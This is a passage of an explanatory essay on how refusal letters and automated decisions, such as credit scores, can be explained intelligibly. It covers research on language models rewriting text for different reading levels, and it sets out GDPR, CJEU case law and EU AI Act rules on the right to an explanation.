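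Broniatowski draws on psychological research suggesting that people take in the exact value and the gist at the same time, and prefer to decide using the least precise version that still makes a meaningful distinction. People also differ in how well they can get the gist from technical detail. He concludes that systems should adapt their output to different users.

Choosing the gist for someone else also involves choosing values. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a system calculates that a patient has a 5% to 10% chance of a bacterial infection and recommends no antibiotics. The gist would be that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping, could cause side effects and could harm others by encouraging resistance. But Broniatowski notes that an expert might still prescribe them to an especially vulnerable patient, on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry.

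To that doctor, 10% isn't "virtually nil", and she would have no chance to disagree if she saw only the gist. A letter should therefore usually include the number, the gist, and who decided what the number means. "You scored 2" is useless to the applicant by itself, and "You were a poor risk" is the bank's opinion. "You scored 2, and we lend to people who score 5 or more" shows her how far she was from getting a loan and that the bank chose the cut-off.

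### Rewording by language models

A language model could turn the bank's record into a letter for any reader in seconds. Researchers have mostly tested whether such texts match the requested reading level, and have much less evidence on whether readers understand more.

In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) asked four open models to label texts, for example as hateful or not. They also asked the models to justify each label to a student at one of four levels, from sixth grade to college. The models wrote more simply for younger students, but the justifications differed less between levels than they should have. Five people trained in computational linguistics or machine learning read 200 of the justifications and identified the requested level 23.7% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

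The models were sometimes less accurate when they wrote more simply. On one collection of abusive posts, three of the four models chose the correct label about four to five percentage points less often when writing for sixth-graders than for college students. Accuracy did not fall consistently on the other tasks. An automatic grader tended to find more mistakes in the simpler justifications, though usually minor ones.

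The five readers agreed with the model's label 78.3% of the time, although the models were right only about half the time on that task. If the sample was typical, the readers accepted a wrong label in at least 28 of every 100 cases. The justifications may have been persuasive whether or not the label was correct. But people often disagree about what counts as hate speech, and the researchers didn't ask the readers to judge the posts without a justification, so we don't know how much the justifications influenced them.

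In *ELI-Why* (2025), Joshi, He and colleagues had GPT-4 answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. People who guessed the intended reader were right for 50% of GPT-4's answers, compared with 79% of the texts that the researchers had chosen from websites. Many of GPT-4's answers seemed written for high-school readers, whatever level was requested.

Joshi and colleagues also asked adults at each level whether an answer gave them new information that connected with what they already knew. GPT-4's answers did so about 20% less often, in relative terms, than the texts from websites. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models may do much better.

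Their automatic measures also suggest that rewording an answer can change what it is about. GPT-4 described how something happens in 64% of its answers for graduates and 55% of its answers for elementary readers. The rest were more about purpose. "Plants shed pollen because the tips of their anthers dry out" and "Plants shed pollen in order to reproduce" are both true, but the second isn't a simpler version of the first.

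Training a model to write at a particular reading level works better than just instructing it to. In *Classroom AI*, Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026) trained six versions of a small OpenAI model, one for each reading level from grades 1–2 to adult. Measured by a combination of seven readability formulas, the trained versions reached the requested level 35.64 percentage points more often than prompting did. They were also nearly as accurate as the original model on multiple-choice science questions. Among 208 adult participants, those who ranked the answers by difficulty put them in roughly the intended order.

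Simpler words don't make every idea easier to understand. One participant gave the lowest mark to a clear answer about part of a computer's operating system because "lower elementary students will struggle with the concept itself". Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully address this problem.

Readability formulas mostly count things like sentence length, syllables and unfamiliar words, so they can also reward a text for leaving things out. Compare two versions of a sentence from the bank's letter:

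- "You would have got the loan with an income of £55,000 or more, provided that you missed no more payments."
- "You would have got the loan if you earned more."

The second is easier to read, but it has lost both the target and the condition.

Stating a child's age improves what models write for children, at least by one measure. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested answers to questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Hints that a child was asking raised scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and giving the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. But a language model did the scoring, and it judged whether the answers were safe and suitable, not whether a child could understand them.

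None of these four studies tested comprehension by asking readers to apply what they had read, and none had children judge the texts. A bank that uses a model to reword its letters should check every figure and condition against the record, and ask some applicants what they would have to do to get the loan.

### What European law requires

Under Article 12(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that tell people how they use their data must do so in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. They must use clear and plain language, "in particular for any information addressed specifically to a child". If the clinic wrote to the girl about her photograph, it would have to choose words that suited a child. The requirement about children wouldn't apply to a letter to her father about her.

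The Court of Justice of the European Union has since considered whether a formula is intelligible enough. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to CDBF, a Swiss site on banking law, the contract would have cost €10 a month, and an administrative court in Vienna thought the customer was entitled to the formula behind the score, among other things.

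The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that, under paragraph 59 of the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The court also suggested telling people to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

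If a company objects that its method is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side. A judge may therefore see details that the customer doesn't, but the customer must still get an account she can understand.

US law puts more weight on giving the real reasons. Broniatowski quotes a rule that requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit and to describe accurately the factors they "actually considered or scored". A refusal letter needs to be both accurate and easy to understand, because neither quality guarantees the other.

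For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts several common kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, including feature attributions and contrasts with similar applicants who got a different result. The experts, who completed nine questionnaires and six interviews, found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. To the experts, an explanation seemed more compliant with the GDPR if it helped people exercise their rights, but the researchers could not say that any one method complied. Nine experts are too few to represent the legal profession, and none was a refused customer. Still, if people who work on law and AI struggle with these explanations, most customers probably will too.

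The EU's AI Act adds another right. *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) covers certain decisions that an organisation bases on output from a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers partly automated decisions, so it could help someone whose application an employee refused after looking at a score.

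It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. According to the amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, the postponed sections include the provision that classifies credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk, and they apply to those uses only from 2 December 2027. In December 2026, a bank could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk yet. A customer could reply that Parliament would have postponed Article 86 too if it had wanted to delay it. A customer refused by a fully automated system can already rely on the GDPR.
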